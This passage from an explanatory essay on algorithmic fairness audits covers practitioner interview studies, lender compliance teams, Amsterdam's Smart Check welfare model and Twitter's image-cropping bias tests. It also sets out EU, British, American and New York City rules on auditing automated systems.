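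After the full launch, auditors keep checking random samples of deleted and surviving posts for each group. Appeals can supply examples of mistakes, but differences in appeal rates can make a disparity look reversed. If 20% of standard English authors appeal wrongful deletions and 5% of AAE authors do, successful appeals will be nearly three times as common per permitted post in standard English, even though the classifier makes more mistakes on AAE.

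Larkspur also needs to repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, policy or threshold, or when a supplier updates its product. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective API's toxicity scores changed enough over time to alter how several models ranked. Larkspur can rerun its swap tests within minutes of an update, but it also needs newly labelled posts, because slang changes and because engineers may have adjusted the classifier to do well on the old test.

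## Whether company audits work, and what the law requires

The fictional company Larkspur has a budget for annotators, an agreed limit and managers who respect that limit. People who test real software for bias often report that their employers lack at least one of these.

### What practitioners report

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an early study, drew on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and a survey of another 267 practitioners. Most interviewees said their teams considered data collection the most important place to intervene, while researchers mostly treated the data as fixed and looked for better algorithms. Auditing methods usually required each person's race or gender, but teams often had this information only at a coarser level than the individual. Teams also struggled to predict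 which groups a product might harm. Many people declined to take part because they feared leaks to the press, so the sample may miss the companies with the most to hide.

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. These teams also had trouble choosing groups and collecting data, and business pressures led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Madaio and other colleagues had earlier designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies (summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*). The researchers recognised that a procedure alone can't settle conflicts between values.

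For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners whose work covered 23 countries. Teams still often put fairness behind model performance, delivery dates and missing features, and they documented it inconsistently. With about one interviewee per country, the sample is too small to compare countries, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to large American companies.

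Data on race and other traits is also still scarce. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that most institutions that run audits lack complete data, and that which data is missing changes the disparity they report and the remedy they choose. For example, suppose a platform wrongly flags 4% of a group's users. If only a quarter of those users state their race, but half of the group's other users do, an audit of the users who state their race will show an error rate of about 2%.

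American law has required lenders to be fair for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." The lenders had these teams mainly because examiners from the regulators visit regularly, whether or not they suspect anything, and lawsuits worried them less.

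But these teams usually can't stop a launch. They advise, and an executive may decide that a fairer model costs too much and accept the legal risk. Some lenders refuse any loss of accuracy. One vendor thought this was inconsistent, because the same companies let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it.

Many lenders also keep data on race away from the engineers who build the models, because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. At some, the engineers can't see the test results either. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another lender lets its engineers query an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, since 150 runs could reveal the racial data indirectly.

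The quality of lenders' audits varies widely. One lender searched a wide range of possible models for a fairer one, while another often skipped statistical testing if a model used ordinary credit data. The interviews are good evidence that regular examinations make companies set up audits. They are weaker evidence that the audits reduce discrimination, because Black and colleagues didn't measure lending decisions or interview anyone from smaller lenders.

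### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam took care in building Smart Check, a policing algorithm that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted experts, tested for bias, published an entry in a government register and gave journalists the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated together.

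The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. A wrong flag could still harm an applicant, since investigators may demand bank records or visit the person's home. A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

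The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
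| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that every group would face needless investigations at the same rate. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged about 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones. But their false positive rate, which counts only applicants who didn't need investigating, was 1.7 times as high. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones warranted investigation, which is why the two ratios differ. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would have met its own standard, but the false positive rate would have been about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

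The data scientists reweighted the training examples to correct the bias. Among past applications that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. They did the opposite for applications that did not deserve investigation. This nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure, but parents, a group the city had not checked for bias, fared worse than before.

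In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

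Chance may explain part of the reversal. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 12% of the men, a gap of 22% in either direction would arise by chance about 12% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, such a gap would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause for the reversal, though the large number of flags suggests the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants.

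The early test exposed a serious bias before it harmed anyone, but the check on the repair was weak. The city apparently judged the corrected model on the same applications that had revealed the bias, and then used it on real people. A second silent run on new applications could have revealed the reversal without subjecting anyone to an investigation.

In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Cursor that discrimination can only really be determined after it has occurred. Her view is too pessimistic about the first Smart Check model but fits the second better. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, written before the pilot, still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive characteristic.

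Cancelling the project did not remove bias either. Caseworkers took over again, and the city's own tests had shown that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Twitter's cropping tool

Twitter's case is nearly the reverse, because its test before launch found no bias. From 2018 the company used software to crop photographs in users' feeds. The software predicted which point in a picture people would look at first and centred the crop there. It wasn't a policing algorithm, but Twitter tested it for bias in much the same way. In September 2020, users posted examples in which it cropped out Black people and kept white people.

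Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the original test. Engineers put two faces from different groups into one image and recorded which face the software chose, repeating this 200 times for each pair of groups. They concluded the software had no racial or gender bias. The company admitted it should have published the test when it launched the tool.

After the complaints, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (*Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021) repeated the experiment at the company with photographs of celebrities, running 10,000 trials for each pair of groups. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the software chose white people over Black people 54% of the time and women over men 58% of the time. An unbiased tool would have chosen each group 50% of the time.

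The first test was too small to detect the racial gap reliably. With 200 trials, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 7 percentage points

If the true rate were 54%, the result would be statistically significant only about 20% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 1,200 trials, which a computer can run quickly if it has enough photographs.

The choice of photographs also mattered. Most of the celebrities stood in front of dark backgrounds, and Yee and colleagues suspected that the software favoured lighter skin because it contrasted more with them. In a user's informal experiment with white backgrounds, the software favoured Black people. Yee and colleagues put their test's margin of error at one percentage point, but this applies only to their collection. It contained only 213 photographs of white women, so the result from another collection could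 easily differ by a few points.

Yee and colleagues recommended removing Twitter's cropping tool rather than trying to equalise the rates, because even a perfectly balanced tool would still take away users' choice of how to present themselves. Twitter began showing standard photographs in full in 2021. It could withdraw the tool fairly easily because users can choose their own crops, but a large platform can't simply stop looking for abuse.

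That summer Twitter published the code and offered prizes to anyone who found further biases. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes entries showing that the software favoured younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned faces, rarely selected people with white hair, and favoured English over Arabic script. The company's audit had covered only race and gender. In one week, more than 30 entrants found problems that a member of Twitter's ethics team said would have taken the company a year to identify.

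Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, was less impressed by the bounty. The prizes totalled $7,000, about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and most entrants received nothing. Twitter had also opened only a minor tool to testing, one that anyone could already test by posting pictures, and not the software that ranks posts and targets advertisements. A bounty on a moderation classifier would be more useful, but it would help people who want to evade it. A company could reduce that risk by letting selected researchers test the classifier under supervision.

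### European Union law

Twitter and Amsterdam chose to publish their results. The EU's Digital Services Act now makes some disclosure compulsory for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The largest platforms have had to comply since August 2023. They must assess each year whether their services endanger fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover their moderation systems, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find.

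The Act also requires a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must publish the audit and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report, though it can remove confidential passages. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

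The auditor judges whether the company has met its legal duties, but the law sets no maximum gap between groups' error rates. A platform might therefore pass with a careful written discussion of discrimination, even if it reports no false positive rate for any dialect.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about testing, but covers different systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote facial recognition, some software that assesses a person's risk of offending, and software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Smart Check would probably fall into the last group. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

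These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Act also addresses the shortage of group data. European privacy law generally forbids companies to process data about race, religion or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another special ground. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work, and must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems,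 which would matter for moderation classifiers.

### The British equality duty

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to policing software in *Bridges* (2020), in which Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition.

The court held that the force had broken the law by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased. The court considered it understandable that the supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the force still had to satisfy itself that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. The force also argued that an officer checked every match. The court replied that people make mistakes too, and that the duty concerns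 the process an authority follows, whatever the outcome.

After *Bridges*, ignorance of bias is therefore a poor defence, but authorities need a defence only if someone takes them to court. The Home Office published the bias in its national database search more than five years after the judgment. Essex Police, too, at first relied on tests of other companies' algorithms. The duty also doesn't bind private platforms, except when they carry out public functions. The Equality Act forbids them to discriminate indirectly against their users, but it doesn't expressly require them to test their software.

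### The American retreat

Federal policy in the United States has moved in the other direction. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and, as Black and colleagues recount, suggested that such liability "violates our Constitution". In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive its funding, which include many police forces. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private citizens from suing under those rules, so they depended on the government to enforce them.

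The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which examines large lenders, announced that it would no longer base bias examinations or enforcement solely on statistical evidence. It later removed disparate impact from its main lending regulation. Black and colleagues think the announcement essentially ended the Bureau's review of disparate impact. If regular examinations were the main reason lenders tested their models, many may now test less. The interviews took place too early to show whether they do.

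The law has changed less than its enforcement. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue over it, and courts have consistently read the lending statute to cover it too. But these laws deal with jobs, housing and credit, so they seldom help someone whose post a platform wrongly deleted.

### What mandated audits have achieved

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule for sex, race and combinations of the two, but the law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although publishing it might make the employer easier to sue for discrimination.

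Few employers seem to have published audit reports or the notices that the law requires them to give applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is ignoring the law or has no such tool.

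The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The law's results are a reason to be wary of audit requirements that let companies decide whether they are covered, but they provide little evidence about well-enforced audits. Lending examiners can enter a company and ask to see its tests without waiting for a complaint. Even so, Black and colleagues found that some lenders mainly produced documents to justify a disparity they intended to keep.

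### Inside and outside auditors

Internal auditors usually see a product earlier and in more detail than outsiders do. But they depend on managers who may not welcome their findings, as when Facebook halted its research on Instagram's account-removal rules. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed nearly all of the ethics team that had audited the cropping tool.

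Outsiders can publish unwelcome results and may notice groups that employees overlook, as the bounty entrants did. But they aren't automatically independent, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Deloitte was among the organisations that approved Smart Check, while the unpaid critics on the city's advisory council opposed it. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock welcomed Twitter's decision to open its code but argued that companies also need internal teams to look for bias and harm.

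Outside evidence about systems in use is still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that few deployed public systems have had this kind of examination. Moderation has a similar gap. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, moderation and related work, and found little research on appeals or on how performance changes over time.

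Privacy law is one obstacle to outside audits. Amsterdam couldn't legally give journalists the records of individual applicants, so the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only group totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this was probably the first arrangement of its kind. It let the journalists discover the bias against parents, which the city had never looked for.

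The method requires trusting the city, which could have altered the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A regulator with the power to inspect the original records could check such totals. A platform could use the same method to let outside researchers measure its wrongful removals by dialect or religion without sharing any user's posts.
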